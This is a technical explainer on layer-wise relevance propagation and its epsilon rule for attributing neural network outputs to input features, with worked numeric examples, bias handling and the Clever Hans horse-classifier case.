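# Layer-wise relevance propagation and the epsilon rule for explaining neural network outputs

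## What does it mean to divide a network's output among its inputs?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It starts from the number the network computed for one input, such as an image, and passes that number backward through the layers until every input feature, such as a pixel, has a share of it. A positive share counts as evidence for the output and a negative share as evidence against it. Users mostly view the shares as a heatmap with the same shape as the input. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) classes LRP as a decomposition method, as opposed to methods that perturb the input, measure the output's local slope or fit a simpler stand-in model. LRP has several variants, which differ in how they split a neuron's share among the neurons that feed it. The epsilon rule (LRP-ε) splits the share in proportion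 to what each of those neurons contributed, and adds a small term ε to the denominator to keep the division stable.

All of this assumes that a function's output can be divided among its inputs, which is clearly true for some functions but less clear for neural networks. Much of the disagreement about LRP and competing methods comes from this question.

### The parts of a network

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a set of simple units, the neurons. Numbers enter at the first layer and travel in one direction. Neuron j takes the activations a_i of the neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight w_ij, sums the products and adds a constant b_j, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation:

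z_j = Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j

The neuron then applies a nonlinear activation function σ and passes on a_j = σ(z_j). Two common choices are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve that flattens towards −1 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. An explanation is usually computed for the logit of one class, and f(x) is the output being explained for input x.

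The gradient of f at x consists of the partial derivatives ∂f/∂x_i, one for each feature. Each is the rate at which the output changes when x_i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all of them in one backward pass. It multiplies the weights and the slopes σ'(z) of the activation functions along each path from the output to an input, then sums over the paths.

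Attribution is the task of giving each input feature a number for its contribution to one output for one input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define it as picking a target neuron and finding one score per feature. This task is narrower than understanding the network. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that most attribution scores are associations relative to a chosen reference, and that they become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

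### The easy case

Take a linear model without a bias:

f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n

Here nobody needs a method. The term w_i x_i involves feature i and no other, and the terms sum to the output with nothing left over. Each term is a contribution in the most ordinary sense of the word. (A bias already spoils this a little, because it belongs to no feature. One can leave it unassigned or spread it over the features, and the model itself favours neither.)

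Even in this case there are two different questions to ask, and Ancona and colleagues separate them with an example about money. A linear model predicts an investor's total capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2

The investor would gain more by putting the next dollar into the second investment, which returns about ten times as much per dollar as the first. This comparison uses only the coefficients, 1.05 and 10, which are the partial derivatives of C and measure its sensitivity to each investment. Suppose the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, so that C is 115,000. The first investment contributed 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 and the second 10 × 1,000 = 10,000. (The last figure appears in the paper as 1,000, which is an error because the total would then fall short of 115,000.) The first investment accounts for most of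 the capital despite its smaller coefficient, because the investor put much more money into it.

Ancona and colleagues call the coefficients local attributions and the products global attributions. The labels are a bit unfortunate, since much of the field reserves "global" for explanations of a whole model, but the distinction is important. A gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in each input, while LRP aims to measure how much each input contributed to the existing output.

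### Four terms for the harder case

The obvious way to carry the linear answer over to a network is to put the derivative where the coefficient was. This gives Gradient × Input, which scores feature i as

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

For a linear model the derivative is w_i, so the formula returns w_i x_i exactly. For a network it uses the slope at the actual input, which in effect treats the slope as constant between zero and that input.

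The phrase "down to zero" implies a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. Every contribution is measured relative to a baseline. All zeros is the usual choice, but Sarpong and Commey also list the average input, samples from the training data and, for images, a blurred copy. The choice can change which input appears to contribute most. Suppose that our investor would have put 95,000 dollars into the first investment in any case, and nothing into the second. Relative to that baseline, the first investment contributed 1.05 × 5,000 = 5,250 dollars and the second still contributed 10,000, so the ranking reverses again. Both baselines are valid, but they suit different questions.

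Completeness means that the attributions sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. If the baseline output is zero, they sum to the output. Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, are designed to satisfy completeness.

The leave-one-out score is more direct. To compute it, one sets a single feature to its baseline value, runs the network again and records how far the output drops. Ancona and colleagues use this procedure with a zero baseline, under the name Occlusion-1, as their benchmark for methods that perturb the input. Its appeal is that every score comes from an actual experiment on the network. However, it is slow because each feature needs its own forward pass, and the scores depend on how much one removes at a time. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the scores were concentrated on the main subject only when the squares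 were large.

### Why a nonlinear function resists division

In the linear case, Gradient × Input and leave-one-out agree, and both are complete. With ReLUs, agreement and completeness can fail, even in functions as small as these three. Each function outputs 1 at the input shown and 0 at the all-zero baseline, so a complete attribution must sum to 1.

| Behaviour | Function | Input | Gradient × Input | Leave-one-out |
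|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features needed | ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Either feature suffices | ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) | (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| One feature opposes | ReLU(x_1 − x_2) | (3, 2) | 3 and −2 | 1 and −2 |

When the function needs both features, removing either one reduces the output to zero, so each feature gets full credit and the credits sum to 2. When either feature suffices, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the output is 1. In the last row, the two methods disagree. Gradient × Input gives 3 and −2, which sum to 1. But deleting x_1 only lowers the output from 1 to 0, because the ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so leave-one-out credits x_1 with 1 rather than 3.

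No method can give scores that match every removal for the function that needs both features. Removing x_1 alone lowers the output by 1, so R_1 would have to be 1, and R_2 would have to be 1 for the same reason. But removing both also lowers the output by 1, so R_1 + R_2 would have to be 1 as well, which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues prove the general version for the five methods they compare, including LRP-ε: the scores match the removal of every possible subset of features only when the model behaves linearly. Their intuition is that one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to describe how features interact. The problem disappeared in one of their experiments, where all five methods coincided on a very shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, apparently because each word added to the score more or less independently of the others.

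Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the function that needs both features, one might use symmetry to justify giving each feature half the total, but few real networks are symmetric in their inputs.

So any method must make some further assumption, and methods with different assumptions will give different answers, as they do in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, which the toy functions above support, and that authors should report the assumptions along with the heatmap.

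### Where LRP came from

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They applied it to multilayer neural networks and to kernel classifiers over Bag of Words features, both then among the leaders in image recognition contests. Bag of Words features summarise an image by how its small patches match a vocabulary of visual patterns, and the kernel classifier compares this summary with those of training images. Both kinds of classifier acted as black boxes, and the researchers wanted a human expert to be able to check their decisions. They noted that a yes or no answer is of limited value when the interesting question is where in the image something occurs. Their method works on an already trained classifier and needs no labels for individual pixels.

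Gradient maps already existed, but they measure sensitivity, and Bach, Binder and colleagues wanted to measure contribution, in the terms of the investment example. They had two objections to using the gradient. First, a function's slope at a point has no direct relationship to its value there, so the slope cannot account for the value. Second, they wanted to explain a decision relative to the state of greatest uncertainty, the boundary where f(x) = 0 and the classifier favours neither class. The gradient at x need not point towards the nearest part of that boundary, and may instead point towards a nearby peak or trough on the same side.

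Requiring the scores to sum to the output does not determine a unique set of scores. The paper shows this with a linear classifier. If two features contribute 5 and −3, the output is 2. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the terms gives 1.25 and 0.75. These scores have the right sum, but the second feature now appears to support an output that it lowered. Scores of 5 and −3 have the same sum and make far more sense. The paper therefore defines LRP as a set of constraints, chiefly that the relevance in each layer sums to the output, and treats specific propagation formulas as different ways to satisfy them, exactly or approximately.

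One of the paper's early tests illustrates what the scores look like when the method works well. It used a Bag of Words classifier trained to tell image tiles that contained a polygon from tiles that contained only circles or nothing. Each tile had a single label, which didn't indicate where the shapes were. In the resulting heatmap, pixels near polygons received positive scores, pixels near circles weakly negative ones, and empty regions scores close to zero. According to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a page by Fraunhofer HHI's explainable-AI group, researchers have since extended the method to recurrent networks and to some models outside deep learning, such as k-means clustering.

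### The horse classifier

The best-known use of LRP is linked to Clever Hans, a horse from Berlin who became a sensation in the early 1900s because he could apparently do arithmetic. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) recount in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that in 1907 he was found to be reading the examiner's body language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that he could not answer when he could not see the human face. Machine learning researchers now use his name for models that get the right answer from an unintended cue in the training data.

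Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, a relative of the Bag of Words models, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 object classes. On sheep the network was far ahead, with an average precision of 74.04% against 49.58%. On horses the two were nearly level, at 81.60% and 80.45%, but the heatmaps suggested that only the network had learned to recognise a horse. The network's relevance lay on the horse, while nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's lay in the bottom-left corner, where a close look revealed a copyright tag. The Fisher vector heatmaps came from an epsilon-stabilised rule with ε = 100. This rule does not preserve the total relevance, but they preferred it because it did best in tests that perturbed the highest-scoring regions and measured how far the prediction fell.

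Editing the photographs provides convincing evidence for what the heatmap alone could only suggest. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about one-fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag. Cutting it out markedly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the network's virtually unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

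The network also used shortcuts of this kind. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of whole classes by similarity, a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. They found that for some aeroplane pictures the network relied on the padding added to make the image square, which in those pictures was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The team had missed this when they earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

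## How does LRP define relevance so that the scores add up to the output?

Because LRP is a set of constraints and not one algorithm, two procedures can give different scores for the same prediction and both count as LRP. Bach and colleagues write the main constraint, conservation, as a chain of equal sums with one sum per layer:

f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_d R_d

Here j indexes the neurons of one layer, i the neurons of the next layer towards the input, and d the input features. The chain starts at the output neuron, whose relevance is f(x), and ends at the input features.

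This equation constrains only the totals. It doesn't determine how much relevance each neuron should get or from where, so Bach and colleagues also track the relevance passed between individual neurons.

### Messages between neurons

A message R_i←j is the amount of relevance that passes from neuron j down to neuron i, one of its inputs. Messages run along the same connections as the activations, in the opposite direction. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages that arrive from the neurons it feeds:

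R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

Each neuron must also pass on exactly what it holds, so its outgoing messages sum to its relevance:

Σ_i R_i←j = R_j

Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a network of seven neurons. Neurons 1 to 3 are inputs, 4 to 6 form a middle layer and 7 is the output. Neuron 3 feeds neurons 5 and 6, so R_3 = R_3←5 + R_3←6. Neurons 2 and 3 feed neuron 6, so R_6 = R_2←6 + R_3←6. The message R_3←6 appears in both equations because it passes from neuron 6 to neuron 3.

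Conservation follows from this double appearance. If we add up all the messages between two layers and group them by sender, we get the total relevance of the upper layer. If we group the same messages by receiver, we get the total for the lower layer:

Σ_j R_j = Σ_j Σ_i R_i←j = Σ_i Σ_j R_i←j = Σ_i R_i

The argument applies to every pair of neighbouring layers, so the relevance scores at the input add up to f(x). Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, where Kirchhoff's law requires the current entering each junction to equal the current leaving it, so the same holds for the whole circuit. They credit Landecker and colleagues with an earlier propagation method for hierarchical networks.

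Conserving relevance at every neuron is a stricter condition than conserving each layer's total. The totals would still match if one neuron lost relevance and its neighbour gained the same amount. Bach and colleagues adopt the stricter condition as their main constraint.

### Why conservation is not enough

The 2019 paper *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* treats global conservation as the property that lets a reader interpret each score as an input's share of the prediction. Conservation is necessary for that interpretation but far from sufficient. If every neuron sent all its relevance to the first input on its list, both sums would still hold, but the scores would explain nothing.

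A more tempting counterexample is the split by absolute size, which turned the terms 5 and −3 into scores of 1.25 and 0.75. Bach and colleagues state it for any linear classifier with a bias,

f(x) = b + Σ_d α_d φ_d(x_d)

where φ_d is some function of feature d alone and α_d is its weight. The split gives feature d the score

R_d = f(x) · |α_d φ_d(x_d)| / Σ_d' |α_d' φ_d'(x_d')|

The fractions sum to 1, so the scores sum to f(x). The fractions are also never negative, so every score takes the sign of f(x), and a heatmap made this way could not show evidence both for and against a decision.

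Their better alternative is

R_d = b/V + α_d φ_d(x_d)

where V is the number of features. Each feature gets its own term, sign included, plus an equal portion of the bias. These scores also sum to f(x). (A large bias can still overturn the sign of a small term, which is one reason to keep biases separate.)

It is hard to identify a formal constraint that rules out the absolute-value split. Bach and colleagues ask that positive scores denote positive contributions, but they do not make the sign behaviour of their preferred rule a requirement for LRP. They also suggest an optional ordering constraint that when a neuron's relevance and its summed inputs are both positive, a larger positive contribution should never receive a smaller message. The absolute-value split satisfies this constraint. The definition is therefore quite permissive, and most of what makes a heatmap informative comes from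 the choice of rule.

### The basic rule, LRP-0

The natural place to look for a rule is the forward pass. There, neuron i adds the amount a_i w_ij to the pre-activation of neuron j. Leaving biases aside for now, z_j is the sum of these amounts, so the fractions a_i w_ij / z_j sum to 1. Multiplying R_j by that sum changes nothing:

R_j = (a_1 w_1j / z_j) · R_j + (a_2 w_2j / z_j) · R_j + …

The constraint on outgoing messages also writes R_j as a sum with one term per input. Matching the two sums term by term gives the message

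R_i←j = (a_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j

and adding up the messages that arrive at neuron i gives LRP-0:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j

The formula fails when z_j is zero, which is why the epsilon rule adds a small term to the denominator.

For a single linear layer, the rule scores each feature by its own term in the sum. Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) work through this case in *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, where they used LRP to find which moments of a stride let a network recognise a walker. The output's relevance and the denominator are both f(x), so they cancel and feature i receives x_i w_i. The terms 5 and −3 therefore get scores of 5 and −3.

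The derivation shows that LRP-0 satisfies the constraints, but not that it is the right rule, since the same algebra works for any fractions that sum to 1. The argument for these particular fractions is that they reflect the terms the neuron actually added up, which is plausible but not a proof. Bach and colleagues called their rules heuristic and left open whether the proportional split could be justified analytically. They also worried that the procedure is greedy: it handles one layer at a time, so some relevance might reach a dead end in a lower layer and be spread at random.

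Under this formula, an input whose value is zero always gets zero relevance, so the coding of the data matters. For some of their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Bach and colleagues rescaled the pixels to run from −1 for white to 1 for black, so that the network could draw evidence from both. In the resulting heatmaps, the blank space at the top of a "4" was strong evidence for "4" and evidence against "9", which would have a stroke there. If white pixels had been coded as 0, LRP-0 would have given that blank space zero relevance, however much the network relied on it.

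### Contributions against the trend

The fractions in LRP-0 sum to 1, but a single fraction can be negative or greater than 1. If a_i w_ij and z_j have opposite signs, the fraction is negative, and the message has the opposite sign to R_j. Horst and colleagues describe such an input as firing against the overall trend of the neuron.

If z_j and R_j are both positive, the neuron's activity raised the output, so an input that pushed z_j down receives negative relevance. If z_j is positive but R_j is negative, the neuron's activity lowered the output, so the same input receives positive relevance for reducing that activity. The signs combine as they do when we multiply weights along a path.

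Negative fractions also force other fractions above 1. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to a pre-activation of 1, a relevance of 1 becomes messages of 3 and −2. The messages still sum to 1, but the total absolute relevance grows from 1 to 5.

### Why the rule needs no derivative

LRP-0 uses only the activations, weights and pre-activations, which are all available after an ordinary forward pass. It does not use the slope σ'(z) of the activation function. The activation function still affects how much relevance neuron j holds, because it determines a_j and therefore how much the neuron contributed to the layer above. But Bach and colleagues point out that once R_j is fixed, it is divided among the inputs in the same way for any activation function.

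In code, relevance therefore passes through the activation function unchanged. The function has one input and one output, so there is nothing to divide. Horst and colleagues state this for ReLU and tanh, and *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) does the same for the ReLUs in a much deeper kind of image network. A ReLU that outputs zero contributes nothing to the layer above, so it has no relevance to pass on.

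LRP-0 can therefore handle activation functions with jumps or corners, where a derivative is undefined or useless. But it requires each neuron to apply some function to a sum of terms, with each term depending on only one input. Bach and colleagues show that max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a group, fits this pattern as a limiting case. Layers that normalise a neuron by the activity of its neighbours don't fit it, so they use an approximation for those layers.

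This structure is a minimum requirement and doesn't guarantee sensible scores. Bach and colleagues justify the split for tanh and ReLU by noting that both functions never decrease and equal zero at zero. A logistic sigmoid, however, outputs 0.5 when its inputs sum to zero, and it is hard to see how that 0.5 could be attributed to the inputs.

They also compared tanh and ReLU networks on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons, and found similar heatmaps. This fits the claim that the rule doesn't depend on the type of neuron, though they compared the heatmaps by eye and the task was easy.

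### A worked example with two inputs

Take a network with inputs x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 1, two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases. The hidden pre-activations are

x_1 + x_2 = 3 and x_1 − x_2 = 1

Both are positive, so the ReLUs don't change them, and the hidden activations are h_1 = 3 and h_2 = 1. The output is h_1 − h_2 = 2.

The backward pass starts with a relevance of 2 at the output. The hidden neurons contributed 3 and −1 to it, so their relevances are (3/2) · 2 = 3 and (−1/2) · 2 = −1. The next step sends four messages to the inputs:

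| | From h_1 (relevance 3) | From h_2 (relevance −1) | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| To x_1 | (2/3) · 3 = 2 | (2/1) · (−1) = −2 | 0 |
| To x_2 | (1/3) · 3 = 1 | (−1/1) · (−1) = 1 | 2 |
| Sent | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Each column adds up to the relevance of a hidden neuron, and each row adds up to the relevance of an input. The total is 2 either way, which is a small example of the earlier double sum. The bottom-right message also shows the sign flip. Input x_2 reduced h_2, and h_2 reduced the output, so x_2 receives positive relevance through h_2.

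Input x_1 receives zero relevance because it adds 2 to both hidden neurons and the output subtracts one neuron from the other, so its messages of 2 and −2 cancel. While both neurons are active, the output is (x_1 + x_2) − (x_1 − x_2) = 2x_2, which does not depend on x_1. For example, if we raise x_1 from 2 to 5, the hidden activations become 6 and 4 and the output is still 2.

The network does use x_1, even though LRP-0 gives it a score of 0. If we set x_1 to 0, the pre-activations are 1 and −1, the second ReLU switches off, and the output falls to 1. The leave-one-out score of x_1 is therefore 1. For nonnegative inputs, this network computes x_2 plus the smaller of x_1 and x_2, so increasing x_1 raises the output only until x_1 reaches x_2. The LRP-0 score is a fair description of the part of x_1 above x_2, but it gives little information about the part below.

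The messages hold more information than the final scores. Montavon and colleagues recommend filtering, or keeping only the relevance that flows through a chosen neuron. The inputs get 2 and 1 through h_1 alone, and −2 and 1 through h_2 alone, which shows the cancellation at x_1. They also recommend pooling, or adding up the scores of a group of features. For example, one can add the scores of a pixel's three colour channels, or compare the total inside an object's bounding box with the total outside it. Because relevance is conserved, these totals can be read as portions of the output.

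### What biases do to the sum

If the first hidden neuron has a bias of −1, its pre-activation is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so h_1 = 2. With h_2 = 1, the output is 1. The hidden relevances are 2 and −1.

The second hidden neuron sends −2 to x_1 and 1 to x_2, as before. The first now has three contributions: 2 from x_1, 1 from x_2 and −1 from the bias. Its pre-activation and its relevance are both 2, so the messages equal the contributions. In total, x_1 gets 2 − 2 = 0, x_2 gets 1 + 1 = 2, and the bias keeps −1. These three scores sum to the output of 1, but the input scores alone sum to 2.

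The inputs have the same scores as in the network without the bias, and the bias receives the whole change in the output. This seems right, since the inputs contribute the same amounts as before. But the heatmap leaves out the bias's score, so the scores it shows add up to twice the output.

Bach and colleagues give the general formula for one neuron. With the bias included in z_j, the inputs together receive

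Σ_i R_i←j = R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j)

In the example this is 2 · (1 + 1/2) = 3, more than the neuron's own relevance of 2. When a neuron's pre-activation is positive, a negative bias adds relevance to the inputs in this way, and a positive bias absorbs some. With a bias of +1 instead of −1, the output would be 3, the inputs would still receive 0 and 2, and the bias would receive 1.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) treats each bias as the weight from an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. This restores the bookkeeping. The extra neuron receives messages like any other, but it has no inputs of its own, so its relevance stops there. For LRP-0, "sums to the output" then means

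f(x) = Σ_d R_d + Σ_j (b_j / z_j) · R_j

where the second sum covers every neuron with a bias, in all layers. The input scores alone sum to the output only if the bias terms are zero or happen to cancel.

Authors handle this differently. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, include the bias in the denominator, and so does *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), which then disregards the bias in the rest of the propagation. The formula in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) has only the weighted inputs in the denominator. Bach and colleagues mention a further possibility, which is to hand the bias's share back to the neuron's inputs. They don't fix how, but an even split is the simplest choice. The example shows how much these options matter:

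| Treatment of the bias | x_1 | x_2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias keeps its share | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Share split evenly between the inputs | −0.5 | 1.5 | none |
| Bias left out of the denominator | −0.67 | 1.67 | none |

All three rows sum to 1. In the first, x_1 is neutral, and in the other two it appears to oppose the output, although the network and the input are identical. The last two rows make the heatmap add up only by assigning the biases' relevance to the inputs. The first seems the most honest option, provided that the author reports how much relevance the biases kept.

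That amount can be large, because b_j / z_j grows without limit as z_j approaches zero. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) suggests training a network without biases to get exact conservation, but this doesn't help with a network that has already been trained with them. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls LRP's rules "semi-conservative", which is a fitting term for such networks. The gap is easy to measure by adding up the heatmap and comparing the total with f(x).

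### Why the pass starts from a logit

A classifier ends with a softmax, so f(x) can be either the logit of a class or its probability. Most authors choose the logit. Bach and colleagues started their MNIST heatmaps from the last linear layer, Horst and colleagues remove the softmax before applying LRP, and Koenen and Wright's software leaves out the final activation function by default. Horst and colleagues also set the relevance of all other class outputs to zero, so that the heatmap explains only one class.

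A logit is a weighted sum, so LRP-0 can divide it into contributions, whereas a probability depends on the logits of every class. If "cat" has a logit of 2 and "dog" a logit of 0, the probability of "cat" is about 0.88. If the logit of "dog" drops to −2, the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.98, even though there is no new evidence for a cat. Probabilities also level off near 1. If "dog" has a logit of 0, doubling the logit of "cat" from 5 to 10 raises its probability only from 0.993 to 0.99995.

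If LRP starts with the probability and passes it through the softmax unchanged, as if the softmax were a ReLU, the scores can have the wrong signs. LRP-0 multiplies the starting relevance by fixed fractions, so starting with the probability instead of the logit only rescales the heatmap when the logit is positive, but also reverses the sign of every score when the logit is negative. For example, suppose that contributions of 1 and −3 give a logit of −2, and that the class has a probability of 0.12. Starting from −2 gives the correct scores, 1 and −3. Starting from 0.12 gives −0.06 and 0.18, which makes the evidence against the class look like evidence for it.

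Negative logits are common because the pass can start from any class, including one the network rejected. Bach and colleagues started it from the class "6" for an image of a handwritten "2". The lower part of the digit was strong positive evidence for both "2" and "6", but the score for "6" was negative because the "2" has an arc at the top where a "6" has none.

In this example, the heatmap for the "2" logit highlights the lower part of the digit, which does little to explain why the network preferred "2" to "6". To explain that preference, one can start LRP from the difference between the two logits. LRP-0 is linear in the starting relevance, so the result is the heatmap for "2" minus the heatmap for "6", and evidence the two classes share cancels out.

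## What does the epsilon in the denominator do?

LRP-0 divides by z_j, so its messages can become very large when z_j is close to zero. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and two inputs that contribute 5 and −4.99. Its pre-activation is 0.01, and the messages are

(5 / 0.01) · 1 = 500 and (−4.99 / 0.01) · 1 = −499

The messages still sum to 1, so conservation holds, but each is about 500 times as large as the relevance it came from. They are also unstable. If the first contribution drops by 0.4%, from 5 to 4.98, and the neuron's relevance stays at 1, the pre-activation becomes −0.01 and both messages change sign, to −498 and 499.

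### When the messages explode

A small pre-activation doesn't always cause this problem, because a barely active neuron usually has little relevance to pass on. Under LRP-0, R_j equals a_j times a factor that depends on the layer above. For an active ReLU, a_j = z_j, so the z_j in the denominator cancels. If the neuron in the example is a ReLU that feeds a linear output with a weight of 1, its relevance is 0.01 and its messages are only 5 and −4.99. This may be why Bach and colleagues could compute their MNIST heatmaps for ReLU and tanh networks without a stabilizer.

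The messages become very large when a neuron's relevance does not shrink along with its denominator. A logistic sigmoid neuron outputs about 0.5 at a pre-activation of 0.01, so with an outgoing weight of 2 it would have a relevance of about 1, as in the example. Leaving biases out of the denominator can have the same effect. If the neuron is a ReLU with a bias of 1, it outputs 1.01, but the denominator without the bias is still 0.01. A different propagation rule in the layer above can also give a weakly active neuron a large relevance.

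Without epsilon, the relevance calculation can fail even in a plain ReLU network. If a layer without biases processes a patch of zeros, for example, z_j is exactly zero and the formula becomes 0/0. A computer evaluates this as "not a number", and the value spreads to every score that depends on it.

### The formula and its sign

The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero:

R_i←j = a_i w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

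Here ε is a positive constant, and sign(z_j) is 1 if z_j is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. The size of the denominator is |z_j| + ε, which is at least ε, so no message can exceed |a_i w_ij R_j| / ε in size. With ε = 0.5, the messages of 500 and −499 shrink to 9.80 and −9.78.

The sign is necessary because a plain +ε moves negative pre-activations towards zero, which can create numerical problems that LRP-0 doesn't have. With ε = 0.5, a neuron with z_j = −0.5 would have a denominator of zero. At z_j = −0.49 the denominator would be 0.01, which makes the messages 49 times as large as under LRP-0 and reverses their signs.

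Printed formulas often omit the sign factor on epsilon, including the one in Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of an LRP package for Julia. The omission is mostly harmless in the hidden layers of a ReLU network, because a neuron with a negative pre-activation outputs zero and has no relevance. But the sign matters for tanh neurons, for negative logits, and for any layer whose negative outputs reach the next layer without passing through a ReLU.

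### How much relevance a neuron passes on

If a neuron has no bias, its contributions a_i w_ij sum to z_j. Adding up its messages therefore gives

Σ_i R_i←j = z_j / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j = |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε) · R_j

The neuron passes on the fraction |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε) of its relevance, and ε absorbs the rest. A neuron whose pre-activation z_j has magnitude ε therefore passes on half its relevance. The fraction rises to 90% at a magnitude of 9ε and falls to 10% at ε/9.

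A pre-activation can be small because all the contributions are weak or because strong contributions cancel, and the epsilon rule treats both cases the same way. A neuron with a single contribution of 0.01 loses the same fraction of its relevance as one with contributions of 5 and −4.99, although LRP-0 would have passed all of the first neuron's relevance to its one input. So ε also reduces some messages that were not too large to begin with.

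The losses also compound with depth. The relevance that reaches an input along one path is the LRP-0 amount for that path multiplied by the fraction passed on by each neuron that divides relevance along the way. If ten neurons each pass on 90%, 35% of the LRP-0 amount reaches the input along that path.

With a bias, Bach and colleagues' formula for a neuron with z_j ≥ 0 becomes

Σ_i R_i←j = R_j · (1 − (b_j + ε) / (z_j + ε))

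The bias and ε can offset each other. Take a neuron whose inputs contribute 3 in total and whose bias is −1, so that z_j = 2. With ε = 1, the denominator is 3, so the inputs receive exactly R_j in total. This is a coincidence, since the bias adds a third of R_j to the inputs' total and ε removes the same amount. A heatmap that sums to f(x) is therefore weak evidence that little relevance was lost during propagation.

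### The running example with ε = 0.5

The two-input network from the previous section has hidden activations of 3 and 1 and an output of 3 − 1 = 2. LRP-0 gave scores of 0 and 2. With ε = 0.5 at both layers, the output's denominator is 2.5, so the hidden neurons receive

(3 / 2.5) · 2 = 2.4 and (−1 / 2.5) · 2 = −0.8

These sum to 1.6, and ε has absorbed 0.4. The hidden neurons have denominators of 3.5 and 1.5:

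| | From h_1 (relevance 2.4) | From h_2 (relevance −0.8) | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| To x_1 | (2/3.5) · 2.4 = 1.371 | (2/1.5) · (−0.8) = −1.067 | 0.305 |
| To x_2 | (1/3.5) · 2.4 = 0.686 | (−1/1.5) · (−0.8) = 0.533 | 1.219 |
| Absorbed | 0.343 | −0.267 | 0.076 |

The input scores sum to 1.524, so ε absorbed 0.476 of the output of 2. One entry in the bottom row is negative because h_2 has negative relevance, and absorbing part of that relevance raises the total at the inputs.

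Input x_1 now has a score of 0.305 instead of zero. Under LRP-0, its two messages were 2 and −2, which cancelled. With epsilon, h_1 passes on 86% of its relevance and h_2 only 67%, so the negative message shrinks more than the positive one.

The score of 0.305 for x_1 comes entirely from the unequal losses at the two hidden neurons. It does not reflect the fact that removing x_1 lowers the output by 1, so it is not an improvement. If we delete both ReLUs, the network computes 2x_2 for every input and x_1 has no effect. The activations in this example stay the same, so the epsilon rule still gives x_1 the same score.

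A larger ε makes the imbalance worse:

| ε | x_1 | x_2 | Absorbed | x_1 as a share of the input total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.112 | 1.787 | 0.101 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.305 | 1.219 | 0.476 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.054 | 1.900 | 47% |

With ε = 10, almost all the relevance is gone and the two inputs look nearly equal in importance. A heatmap scaled to its largest score would hide this loss and show only the misleading similarity between the inputs.

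### What a larger ε does to a heatmap

Bach and colleagues compared ε = 0.01 with ε = 100 on photographs, using a pre-trained network that distinguishes 1,000 classes. The larger value gave coarser heatmaps with fewer negative scores. They saw the same pattern with other small and large values.

Bach and colleagues suggest this happens because neurons with small pre-activations produce a large share of the negative messages. Such neurons often have positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel, so they turn much of their relevance into large messages of opposite sign. ε also damps these neurons most. When f(x) is positive, strongly driven neurons tend to have positive relevance and lose little of it. The explanation is plausible and fits the arithmetic above, but they call it a qualitative argument and checked it on only a few images.

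A large ε can also make heatmaps sparser, leaving only a few features with noticeable scores, but it doesn't always. It can do so when some features act mainly through weakly driven neurons, because their relevance is lost at those neurons. In the running example, LRP-0 gives the sparsest possible heatmap, with one feature at zero, and adding ε makes it less sparse.

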